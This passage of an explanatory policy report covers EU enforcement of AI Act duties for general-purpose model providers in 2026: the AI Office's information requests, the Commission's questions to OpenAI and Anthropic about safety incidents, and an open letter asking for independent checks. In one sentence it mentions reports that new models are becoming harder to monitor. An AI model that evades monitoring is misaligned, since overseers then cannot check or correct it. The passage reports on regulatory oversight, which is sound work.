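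On 2 August 2026, the EU gained the power to enforce these duties. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most capable models. By November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

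Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its powers to evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. Independent checks would make it harder for a company to understate what its model can do, but they would not settle how much risk the company may take, which California and the EU both leave largely to the developer.
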